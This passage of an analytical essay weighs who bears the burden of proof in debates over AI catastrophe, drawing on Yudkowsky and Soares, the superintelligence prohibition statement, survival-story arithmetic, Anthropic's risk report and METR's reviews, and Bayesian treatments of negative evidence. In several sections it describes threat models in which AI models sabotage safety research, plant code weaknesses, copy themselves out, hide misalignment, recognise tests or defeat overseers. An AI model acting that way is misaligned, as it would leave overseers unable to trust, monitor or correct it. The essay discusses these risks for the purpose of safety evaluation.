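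Cowen's agnosticism is most useful against confident forecasts. If nobody is good at predicting the medium-term effects of radical technologies, then nobody should be 95% sure that AI will end in catastrophe, or 99.9% sure that it won't. Cowen's own view that the good will considerably outweigh the bad is also such a forecast, so it needs support as much as the pessimists' forecasts do.

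## The view that those who build must show it is safe

Many people who worry about AI want the companies that build it to show that a system is safe before they release it, as aircraft makers already must. AI companies choose to create the risk, while most of the people who would suffer in a disaster have no say in it. And nobody could undo an existential catastrophe or compensate its victims.

This view differs most sharply from Narayanan and Kapoor's on whether people can recover from a failure. If Narayanan and Kapoor's paperclip-fetching system steals from a shop, its owners shut it down and redesign it. People have made most technologies safer by surviving failures and learning from them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that this method won't work for superintelligence, meaning AI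 that can outperform all humans at most mental tasks. Developers can practise only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and what they learn must work the first time on a system that is strong enough to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs. They add that developers grow a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, and that nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will try to do in new situations.

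Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. Such a confident forecast needs very strong support, but the case for putting the burden of proof on builders needs much less. If there is even a modest chance that the first serious failure would be impossible to recover from, someone has to produce evidence of safety beforehand, and the builders have the systems to test.

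### A prohibition with two conditions

The Statement on Superintelligence turns this view into a policy. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, organised it, and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported it on 22 October 2025. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which nobody should lift until both of these conditions hold:

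1. Researchers have reached a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".
2. Superintelligence has "strong public buy-in".

The AI Safety Newsletter reported over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time.

If scientists never agreed on whether the technology was safe, the prohibition would be permanent, whereas under the present arrangement their disagreement allows the companies to continue.

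The second condition concerns consent, and a developer with excellent evidence of safety could still fail to meet it. This makes sense if part of the complaint is that companies are gambling with other people's lives. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026), cites the institute's own US poll, in which 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, inferred from the second figure that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, since a person can want regulation and also want their country to get there first.

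The signatories disagree about how much proof to require. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio says that researchers must find out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through misalignment or malicious use. Taken literally, this standard would exclude even ordinary tools such as kitchen knives. Jon Wolfsthal, a former senior director at the US National Security Council, wants developers to know before they release such a system that it can't escape human control. Stuart Russell, another leading AI researcher, asks only for "adequate safety measures" and denies that the proposal is a ban in the usual sense. He points out that the developers themselves see a significant chance of human extinction. Someone who rejects Bengio's standard as impossible could still accept Russell's, but would then have to say which safety measures are adequate.

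### Survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne shift the burden of proof in another way. Critics of AI risk usually call stories in which AI destroys humanity speculative. Cappelen and colleagues ask these critics to describe and defend a story in which humanity survives. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. In each survival story, one of the premises is false.

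| Route to survival | How humanity survives | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | AI has improved quickly, and companies are devoting a great deal of money and talent to it |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | The whole world has to agree, although each country and company gains by continuing |
| Alignment | The systems' own goals keep them from destroying humanity | Resources are scarce and people plan to control AI, so its goals are likely to conflict with ours |
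| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity | The more powerful the systems are, the more reliable the safeguards must be |

"Destroy" here covers extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to control their own lives. It doesn't cover a future where AI governs but leaves people much personal freedom. "Extremely powerful" is a lower bar than it may sound. Cappelen and colleagues think that millions of AI systems of roughly human ability could be a threat if they ran much of the economy and the weapons. A technical plateau would protect people only if it came before that point.

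They compare the four routes to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and a disaster gets through only if the holes line up. Humanity survives if at least one route holds, so the chance of destruction is the chance that all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the calculation is:

$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.0625$$

That is 6.25%, or one in sixteen. Giving every route an even chance isn't especially pessimistic, but it still leaves a large risk of losing everything.

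The arithmetic can also help an optimist. Doom requires all four routes to fail, so their chances of failure multiply, just as the probabilities of the steps do in a long argument for doom. If each route independently has a 68% chance of holding, the risk is about 1%, and at 90% it is one in 10,000. Cappelen and colleagues argue that an optimist would have to be "unreasonably confident" to rule out any significant risk. That may be right, but it doesn't follow from four independent routes with decent odds. Their argument works only if some of the routes are unlikely to hold or the failures tend to occur together.

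There are good reasons to expect the failures to come together. Fast progress in AI would make a technical plateau less likely, and it would also leave governments less time to agree on a ban and researchers less time to work on alignment and oversight. Suppose that progress is equally likely to be slow or fast, and that each route has a 20% chance of failing if it is slow and an 80% chance if it is fast. Each route still has a 50% chance of failing overall, but the chance that all four fail is now:

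$$0.5 \times 0.2^4 + 0.5 \times 0.8^4 \approx 0.206$$

The risk has more than tripled, to about 21%, although no single route is judged more likely to fail. If the four always failed together, the risk would be 50%. Links between the routes can also reduce the risk. Fast progress might cause a frightening accident early on, and Cappelen and colleagues suggest that people could use such accidents to win support for a ban.

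Cappelen and colleagues call the difficulties "structurally independent", meaning that they are different difficulties. The failure of one route could still make another more likely to fail, and their method of estimating the risk allows for this. They take the routes in order and ask how likely each is to succeed if all the earlier ones have failed. By the time they reach oversight, they are supposing that no barrier or ban stopped AI and that some systems have goals that would destroy humanity. Such systems would have a motive to defeat the overseers and probably the skill to do it.

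They also consider a period of a few thousand years, over which small risks add up. If oversight had a one in a thousand chance of failing each year, it would have about a 63% chance of failing at least once in a thousand years. For a reader who cares mainly about this century, the chance of failure is lower.

Cappelen and colleagues want AI optimists to respond "story by story". But an optimist doesn't have to know which route to survival will hold, just as someone can expect a 95-year-old to die within ten years without knowing the cause. Thorstad might also object that the second premise makes destruction the normal result of powerful AI, so that survival looks like an achievement. On his view, few systems would want to disempower everyone, and the alignment route could hold without anyone doing anything remarkable. The optimist still has to give reasons, however. Someone who puts the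 total risk below one in a thousand needs some idea of which routes make survival so likely.

### When a reassuring argument may be flawed

A developer's safety argument might put the risk of catastrophe at one in a million, but the argument itself could be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), with the Large Hadron Collider as their main example. Physicists had argued that the collider had an extremely small chance of destroying the Earth. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point out that such a figure is the risk only if the argument is sound, and the argument might depend on a false theory, a poor model or a calculation error.

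The total risk has to include both cases:

$$P(\text{disaster}) = P(\text{disaster} \mid \text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(\text{disaster} \mid \text{flawed})\,P(\text{flawed})$$

Say that the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and that the risk is 5% if it is. Then:

$$0.000001 \times 0.99 + 0.05 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0005$$

The risk is about one in 2,000, or 500 times the stated figure of one in a million. Almost all of it comes from the chance that the developer's argument is flawed, so refining the argument until it gave one in a billion would hardly change the total. The total can't be lower than the chance of a flaw multiplied by the risk if the argument is flawed.

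Experts do make such mistakes. In 1954, American physicists tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo, which exploded with about two and a half times the force they had predicted, because they had assumed that one of the two types of lithium in it would contribute little to the reaction.

Adding a second argument helps much more than refining the first. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, both will be flawed only one time in 10,000. With the other numbers unchanged, the total risk falls to about six in a million. But two arguments that rely on the same tests, or on the same assumption about how a model behaves when nobody is watching, could easily be flawed together.

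The same correction applies to arguments for doom. Suppose an argument puts the chance of catastrophe at 95%, but has a 30% chance of being flawed, in which case the risk would be 5%. The overall risk is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 68%. Readers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book should make a similar adjustment even if they can't find a mistake in it.

The results in both examples depend heavily on the 5%, which is a prior, since it is the risk that remains when someone sets the argument aside. An optimist who puts this risk at one in 10,000 would get only two in a million in the first example. The correction therefore can't settle a dispute between people with very different priors, but it stops either side from treating the output of an argument as the probability of the event.

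### Anthropic's case and METR's review

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried to meet this burden in public. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models it had as of 15 July, including one used only internally. The longest argument in the report concerns misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with wide access inside an organisation could tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later disaster more likely. For example, it could spoil safety research, plant hidden weaknesses in code, corrupt the training data of future models or copy itself to outside computers. Anthropic concluded that the risk was low. It had rated the risk "very low" in its previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

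Anthropic defends the conclusion with eight main claims. One is that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning they probably can't deliberately defeat the checks on them without leaving signs. Others are that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that Anthropic would probably stop most kinds of harm before they became catastrophic.

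If the claim about covert capabilities is true, Anthropic can treat its failure to find hidden misalignment as evidence that there is little to find. Walton's investigators reasoned the same way when a thorough search turned up no sign that a man was a spy. Anthropic's search is much weaker evidence if models can hide misalignment well. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its argument, along with the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

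Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the case in October for METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But they reached this view mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

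METR accepted the conclusion but not all of the reasoning behind it. In the terms of the survival stories, METR was relying on a plateau that AI hadn't yet left, while alignment and oversight remained unproved. That kind of assurance won't hold as models improve, and if the next model can do what this one couldn't, Anthropic will need a different argument.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

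Anthropic said in February that the risk that AI will automate research and development was very low, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the evidence didn't adequately support this conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. That may be a good reason, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement.

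Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks that talk of verifying safety claims is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' statements about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. For instance, companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more raw evidence, so that other scientists can form their own views and judge which investigators are good. Independent checking is rare in alignment research too. In Navaie's pilot study of ten papers, nine discussed their own limitations but none cited independent verification of its main claim. He concludes that, even allowing for the small sample, the practice can't be common.

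A burden of proof also needs a consequence for failing to meet it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic has dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic may still choose to slow down, and Cotra notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported slowing some training after a series of incidents in 2026. But if a company can publish an inadequate safety case and carry on, it has accepted a duty to explain itself but not the full burden of proof.

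### Assurance by degrees

Critics object that nobody can prove a general-purpose AI system is safe, because people can make unlimited kinds of requests and no set of tests will cover them all. Navaie, who wants a strict burden on developers, agrees that complete assurance is impossible.

Showing by testing that a system's failure rate is very low takes a very large number of trials. If a system gets through *n* independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. So 3,000 clean trials support a rate below one in 1,000, and supporting a rate below one in a billion would take three billion. This calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. If a model can detect when it is being tested, clean results may be weak evidence of how it acts the rest of the time, however many there are.

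Requiring certainty that AI is safe would be unreasonable and would amount to a permanent ban. Safety rules in other fields don't require it. Navaie compares the problem to clinical trials, which can't include every kind of patient or remove all risk, but still make claims about drugs far more reliable than they would otherwise be.

The evidence of safety required of developers can increase with the damage a system could do. For a model that only drafts letters, ordinary testing may be enough. If a model can change a company's code and data, its developer might also have to plant examples of sabotage, show that the monitors catch them, and let outsiders repeat the exercise. For a system that could overpower its developer, good test results wouldn't be enough, and the developer would need several lines of evidence that don't share a weak point. This scale doesn't set exact thresholds, but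 it gives developers requirements they can meet or fail to meet.

The other objection is that delay has victims too. If AI would lead to a cure for a disease, delaying AI means that some patients will die before the cure arrives. They didn't consent to the delay any more than other people consented to the risks of going ahead. A rule that counts only the deaths caused by going ahead is biased in favour of waiting.

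Requiring less proof of safety for less dangerous systems answers part of this objection. A medical tool that couldn't cause a catastrophe doesn't need the proof that superintelligence does, so patients needn't wait until superintelligence is shown to be safe. The Statement takes this approach, and Hardin says that its supporters want controllable tools for problems in health, energy and education. They would still give up whatever superintelligence could add to those tools. That might be a great deal, and some people who would have benefited will die before a prohibition ends. A permanent loss of humanity's future would be far worse than a delay, but how much delay is justified depends on the probability of that loss and how much the delay would reduce it.

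### The persuasion paradoxes

If builders can't prove safety, perhaps their critics should at least describe the danger in detail. The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks that this is a reasonable thing to ask. When Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein wanted to warn President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they could say which materials would split, how a chain reaction would follow and what American institutions should do. But Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, identifies three "persuasion paradoxes" that make such a warning hard to give about superintelligence:

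- If people can already describe a route to catastrophe in detail, finding that route doesn't take superhuman intelligence.
- A sufficiently strong argument that catastrophe is coming will probably lead people to prevent it.
- The most direct way to convince people is to publish a detailed route to extinction, which is a dangerous thing to publish.

The first is the most serious. If a critic describes an AI system that designs a deadly virus, a sceptic can reply that human scientists might do that too, so the example doesn't show a danger special to superintelligence. If the critic says instead that the system would find a method nobody has thought of, the sceptic can object that there is no method to examine. Nielsen's history gives the critic some support. To someone who knew no nuclear physics, it would seem impossible that two inert lumps of material, each small enough for one person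 to carry, could destroy a city when brought together. Even Admiral William Leahy, who knew a great deal about explosives, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off.

These points can sound like an excuse for never producing evidence. If a danger that has been described is too ordinary to count, one that hasn't been described needs no description, and one that was averted must have been real, then no evidence could show that there was no danger. In that case, Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis would be entirely fair.

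But a person can predict a result without predicting the route to it. A beginner who plays a grandmaster will almost certainly lose, though nobody can list the moves in advance. People can be confident of this because they have a record of grandmasters playing beginners, and no such record exists for superintelligence. Researchers can build a partial one with weaker systems. They can give models a chance to sabotage a task and count how often monitors notice, or measure whether the gap between models and their overseers grows from one generation to the next. If monitors kept catching stronger models just as easily, the pessimists ought to lower their estimates of the risk. So although the first paradox means they don't have to name the final method, they should still say what they expect to see along the way.

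The second paradox applies only when people have acted on a warning. Someone who claims that a warning prevented a disaster should be able to point to what people did differently and show why it would have mattered. If people ignored the warning and powerful systems still caused no catastrophe, that would count against the warning.

The third can be a real reason for secrecy, but critics can still show a dangerous scenario to a few trusted reviewers. Anthropic similarly let METR see evidence that it wouldn't publish. In both cases the public has to trust people who have seen more than it has. A critic who objects when companies withhold evidence can't expect others to give much weight to dangers described only in private.

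## The view that neither side starts with a presumption

Some writers think that neither the people who predict catastrophe nor the people who build AI should lose the argument by default. They argue that anyone with an opinion about how likely something is should give a probability and reasons for it, and that each side should ask how strong the evidence would have to be instead of demanding proof.

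This doesn't mean that every claim starts at 50%. Aijaz and colleagues give the example of someone who remarks that dinosaurs are extinct. Nobody normally asks for evidence of this, but a person who denied it would have to explain why. The claim starts with a very high probability because people already have evidence for it.

### From "too wild" to a prior

Karnofsky wrote his 2021 essay about a reaction that he often met, and had first had himself: the idea of transformative AI this century is so wild that the arguments for it had better be very good. He was thinking of AI that could automate essentially all the human work that speeds up science and technology. He made three estimates:

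- Such AI has a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about a 50% chance by 2060 and about a two-thirds chance by 2100.
- If it arrives, there is at least a 50% chance that humans as we know them will soon stop being the main force in world events.
- If that happens, there is at least a 50% chance that whatever takes over can create a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation lasting billions of years.

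Two thirds times one half is about 33%, and half of that is about 17%. This is roughly how he gets his estimate of a 15 to 30% chance that we live in the most important century.

Karnofsky treats this reaction as a low prior that evidence could raise, just as he treats doubts about the company that hopes to become the next Google. He goes through several simple objections to his forecasts and asks what prior each one supports.

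### How unusual is this century?

There are many centuries, and only one can be the most important. Humans have existed for between 50,000 and about 5 million years, depending on who counts as human, or 500 to 50,000 centuries. If the future is as long as the past, there are 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in all. The prior that any given century is the most important is then between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Karnofsky admits that his own talk of billions of years implies an even lower prior, below 1 in 10 million.

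He replies that if the future is that long, we are living very near its beginning, and the century that launches a galaxy-wide civilisation probably comes early too. He thinks it reasonable to expect the launch within the next 100,000 years, or to give it a 10% chance within the next 10,000. Either way, a given century in that period has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the launch century. He concedes that this is about a hundred times lower than his own estimate, so he still has a burden of proof to meet.

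Karnofsky has further reasons for thinking this century is unusual. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all of earlier history, and he argues that it can't keep growing at the present rate for more than another 80 centuries or so. He doesn't turn this into a prior, but a reader who thought the most important century was equally likely to be any of those 80 would start at 1 in 80. The table shows how much evidence a person would need to get from each starting point to 15%, the bottom of Karnofsky's range.

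| Centuries that might be the most important | Prior | How many times likelier the evidence must be if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| All those in a civilisation lasting billions of years | Below 1 in 10 million | Over 1.7 million |
| 100,000, if humans are 5 million years old and halfway through their history | 1 in 100,000 | About 18,000 |
| The next 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 180 |
| The 80 for which present growth could last | 1 in 80 | About 14 |

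The choice of reference class makes a large difference, and someone who narrows it must not count the same facts twice. If fast growth is the reason for considering only 80 centuries, it can't also be evidence that this century stands out among them. A critic could also deny that the most important century has to come before growth slows down.

### How long people have been trying

The table is about the importance of this century, a much stronger claim than the arrival of transformative AI within it. For a prior on arrival, Karnofsky uses an Open Philanthropy report, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021). Davidson imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, the usual starting date for AI research. Each year this person hears how much time, labour and computing power have gone into AI, and that nobody has yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which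 Davidson defines as programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asks what probability this person should give to AGI being built by 2036.

Davidson treats each year of research as a trial that might have succeeded. A standard formula called the rule of succession would give 20% by 2036, but it assumes that the very first year had a 50% chance of producing AGI, which he rejects as far too high. He considers what first-year chance would suit other ambitious technologies that scientists were seriously trying to build, and technologies that transformed work and society. He settles on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as the central figure. In his preferred version of the model, the chance of success in the next year, after *n* failed years, is then:

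$$\frac{1}{300 + n}$$

After 64 years of failed attempts to build AGI, the yearly chance of success has fallen only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. The chance of success over the next 16 years is about 4%. If people had been trying for 3,000 years, the yearly chance would be 1 in 3,300. Several decades of failure are therefore weak evidence that success is far off. Davidson says that anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must have expected, before research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

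Davidson gets a higher result if he counts effort instead of years. Researchers and computing power have both increased quickly, so the years to 2036 contain many more trials. Counting researchers' work gives 8%, and counting computing power gives 15%. He combines the three methods, keeps a 10% weight on AGI being impossible, and arrives at 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he finds plausible give 1% to 18% by 2036, and he says he set the weights by intuition.

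A reader commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which explains Davidson's model, called the model useless because nobody can say what the "first trial" was, let alone give it a sensible probability. Davidson uses trials to spread belief over how much total effort AGI might take, without claiming that research really consists of separate trials. He argues that a different model with similar inputs would give similar answers. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but the first-year chance is still a judgement, and it affects the answer more than any other input.

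### Growth and hype

Economic growth gives sceptics a better argument. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for about 200 years, and Karnofsky thinks that the AI he has in mind could raise this to 100% or more. At 100% an economy doubles every year, compared with about every 23 years at 3%. If such an acceleration were close, growth should already be rising, but in 2021 it was stagnating in the most developed economies. Karnofsky calls this a reasonable perspective, and it makes him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier.

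He replies that growth has mostly accelerated over the whole of economic history. *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, an Open Philanthropy report, extrapolates that pattern and projects explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. The steady growth of the last 200 years would then be a temporary pause in that acceleration. One possible cause of the pause is that richer people have had fewer children, so more wealth no longer leads to more workers. Machines that did the work of people could remove that limit.

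The model behind this projection can't fully account for the industrial revolution, and its author tells readers to treat its dates as approximate. Researchers also disagree about whether growth accelerated steadily or went through several separate periods with different rates. Davidson, who studied whether growth could exceed 30% a year by 2100, found both explosive growth and stagnation plausible. Someone extrapolating from the last 200 years will expect steady growth, while someone extrapolating from the last 10,000 may expect a sharp rise, so economic history can't justify much confidence in either forecast.

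Karnofsky also considers the complaint that excited technologists have always said that AI was just around the corner. He cites a review of past forecasts that places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the field's earlier mistakes. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", commercial programs for narrow tasks. If this history is right, the sceptic has only one clear wave of failed forecasts about human-level AI, which is too little to establish a reliable base rate. Karnofsky still grants that expectations in that first period were probably too high.

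### The burden that remains

Davidson deliberately leaves most of what people know about AI out of his priors. Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* adds two sources based more directly on AI. A survey of AI researchers implied about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060 and 70% by 2100. The Bio Anchors report estimated when training a model as big as a human brain would become affordable, and gave about 50% by 2055 and 80% by 2100.

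Davidson's prior for transformative AI by 2100 is 20%, and Karnofsky's final estimate is two thirds. Moving from one to the other raises the odds from 1:4 to 2:1, which requires additional evidence that is eight times as likely if transformative AI arrives this century as if it doesn't, a moderate requirement. In a 2022 email to Cowen, published in Marginal Revolution's *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI*, Karnofsky said that these general priors were basically meant to rebut the idea of "a giant burden of proof". He added that he didn't see how anyone could get below about one in three for this century, and asked Cowen to explain his reasoning if his own estimate was far lower.

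Karnofsky doesn't fully explain his reasons either. In *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, Simon and Vasco found his estimates reasonable overall after comparing them with the three reports that give dates, although they calculated an 11 to 42% chance of transformative AI by 2060, below his 50%. They asked him to define transformative AI more clearly and to say how much weight he gave each source. Without those weights, a reader who disagrees with him can't tell which step to dispute.

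Karnofsky also concedes that no expert consensus supports his claims, though he says none contradicts them either, because no established field studies the question. His own organisation produced most of the reports, and some outside reviewers disagreed with them on significant points. A sceptic might therefore prefer to wait until hundreds of experts have criticised one another's work and reached agreement. Karnofsky replies that there may not be time, and that an idea gets serious criticism only after people start taking it seriously.

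Karnofsky also has a more general worry about such scepticism. Somebody will presumably live in the most important century, and if those people habitually dismiss all claims of this kind, they will miss it. The same habit would give the right answer in every other century, but Karnofsky thinks it is worth risking some self-delusion to do the right thing when it matters most. That is a good reason to investigate and perhaps to prepare, but it doesn't make it any more probable that this is the most important century.

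### Arrival and outcome, seen from 2026

Karnofsky's essay is about whether and when transformative AI will arrive. A world run by misaligned AI and a world run by happy digital people would both fit his forecast, so the odds of a good outcome need a separate estimate. By July 2025 he had joined Anthropic, and in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* he put those odds at roughly 50/50, even if people remain reckless. Someone could accept either his dates or these odds and reject the other.

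His dates now look late to many people who follow AI closely. Wiblin said in July 2026, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, that the year's evidence had brought his forecast forward by about a year. He found it plausible that AI could fully automate AI research in 2028, but still saw a real chance of slower progress until the mid-2030s. He quotes Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, who wrote in March that we "no longer have strong quantitative indicators that transformative AI isn't coming soon". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano told him in November that, without a slowdown, there was a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

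The objection from growth remains. According to Wiblin, Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $47 billion by May 2026 and was rising extremely fast. But that is less than 0.05% of the world's annual output, too little to visibly change world growth yet.

The discussion in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026) comes close to how, on this view, people should handle disagreement. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo differ mainly about whether recursive self-improvement will soon accelerate progress dramatically without much more computing power. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20% chance in the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Someone at 15% should move to about even odds after seeing evidence that is about six times more likely if the acceleration is coming than if it isn't. Erdil and Kokotajlo can at least look for such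 evidence, for instance by measuring how much faster research goes when AI does more of it. Even Erdil, the more sceptical of the two, has a median of 2040 for full automation, 20 years before Karnofsky's median for transformative AI.

### When finding nothing is evidence

People on both sides also make arguments from ignorance, which draw a conclusion from a lack of evidence. Examples are "testers found nothing dangerous, so the model is safe" and "nobody has proved it safe, so it is dangerous". In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (2004), the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Ulrike Hahn use Bayes' rule to explain when such arguments are good. They hold that the textbook examples are weak because of their content, and that other arguments of the same form are legitimate.

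Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, compare the claim that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't with the claim that a drug is safe because nobody has found any side effects. The second can be a good argument. How good it is depends on the prior and on two properties of the test. Sensitivity is the chance that the test finds a danger when there is one. Specificity is the chance that it finds nothing when there is no danger. The probability of danger after a clean result is:

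$$\frac{\text{prior} \times (1 - \text{sensitivity})}{\text{prior} \times (1 - \text{sensitivity}) + (1 - \text{prior}) \times \text{specificity}}$$

Suppose that, out of 1,000 AI models of a certain type, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. The table compares two tests with a specificity of 95%, one that catches 90% of dangerous models and one that catches 20%.

| | 90% sensitivity | 20% sensitivity |
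|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 20 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Safe models that pass | 760 of 800 | 760 of 800 |
| Chance that a model that passes is dangerous | 2.6% | 17% |
| Chance that a model that fails is dangerous | 82% | 50% |

A clean result on the sensitive test cuts the probability of danger from 20% to 2.6%. A clean result on the insensitive test cuts it only to 17%, yet in both cases a company could truthfully announce that it had tested the model and found nothing. If the insensitive test does raise an alarm, however, the probability of danger rises to 50%. A developer who uses the insensitive test should therefore give an alarm much more weight than a clean result.

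If the results are independent, about 13 clean results in a row from the insensitive test would be as reassuring as one from the sensitive test. But if a model can recognise the test and behave well each time, later results add almost nothing to the first. METR's doubt that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk is a doubt about their sensitivity. Developers can estimate a test's sensitivity by planting known dangers and counting how many it catches, although a planted danger may be easier to find than a real one.

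The same reasoning applies to people who expect catastrophe. The lack of a safety proof is evidence that a system is dangerous only if someone would probably have proved it safe by now if it were. If nobody knows how to prove any powerful system safe, the proof would be missing whether or not the system was safe, so its absence shouldn't change the estimate of danger. The lack of a proof may still be a good reason to hold the system back.

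Hahn and colleagues also tested whether people respond to the factors that matter in the Bayesian account. In one experiment, 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read short dialogues on topics such as privatising public transport, and rated from 0 to 10 how convinced a character should be. Arguments from reliable sources averaged 5.58, against 3.21 for unreliable ones. Ratings were slightly higher for positive arguments than for negative ones (4.53 against 4.27), and when the character was already fairly convinced (4.47 against 4.32). All three effects were in the direction the theory predicts.

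A second experiment tested 72 undergraduates on arguments that depend on how complete a record is. Suppose you ask whether your colleague Smith is coming to a picnic, and the organiser says, "Smith hasn't said that he's not coming." This is much stronger evidence that he's coming if everyone else has replied than if nobody has. The students judged similar arguments about a library catalogue, a train timetable, hospital notes and a newspaper archive. In the library case, they found it more convincing to conclude that a book was on the shelf because the catalogue didn't list it as absent (6.16) than that it was absent because the catalogue didn't list it as present (4.0). So an argument with the same form as the ghost argument can be persuasive when the record is complete enough.

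These experiments show what students find convincing, and people can be convinced by bad arguments, so the case for calculating this way rests on probability theory rather than on the experiments. But the results suggest that people ordinarily judge arguments by more than their form.

Many philosophers say that the ghost argument fails because it illegitimately shifts the burden of proof. Hahn and colleagues reply that this only labels the failure. If the failure to disprove ghosts were good evidence for them, the believer would have given a reason and would not have shifted the burden. On their account, the argument is bad because our ways of detecting ghosts are poor and ghosts were improbable to begin with. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* defends the legal idea of a burden as a useful model for ordinary argument. The model may well be useful for deciding who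 should speak next or when a discussion can end, but neither decision is evidence of how probable a catastrophe is.

### Can a number express this much uncertainty?

Critics of this approach say that it demands precision nobody has. Narayanan and Kapoor made this complaint about forecasts of AI catastrophe, and Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, answer a general version of it from Walton and others. They point out that people use probabilities because they are uncertain, and can choose how precisely to state them, as they do with lengths, where the difference between 5.5 and 5.7 centimetres often doesn't matter. A person could use only five values, from 10% for "very unlikely" to 90% for "almost certain", and check whether changing them changes the conclusion. Hahn and Oaksford also cite experiments in which people preferred to give their own estimates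 in words but to receive other people's as numbers.

This is a good reply to the charge of false precision, but a rounded number can still be based on very little evidence without showing it. Two people may each give a 50% chance that a coin will land heads, one because they have tossed it a thousand times and know that it is fair, the other because they have never seen it and suspect that it is weighted, but don't know which way. Ten heads in a row should hardly change the first person's estimate but should change the second's a great deal. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe should therefore say what evidence would change that estimate and by how much.

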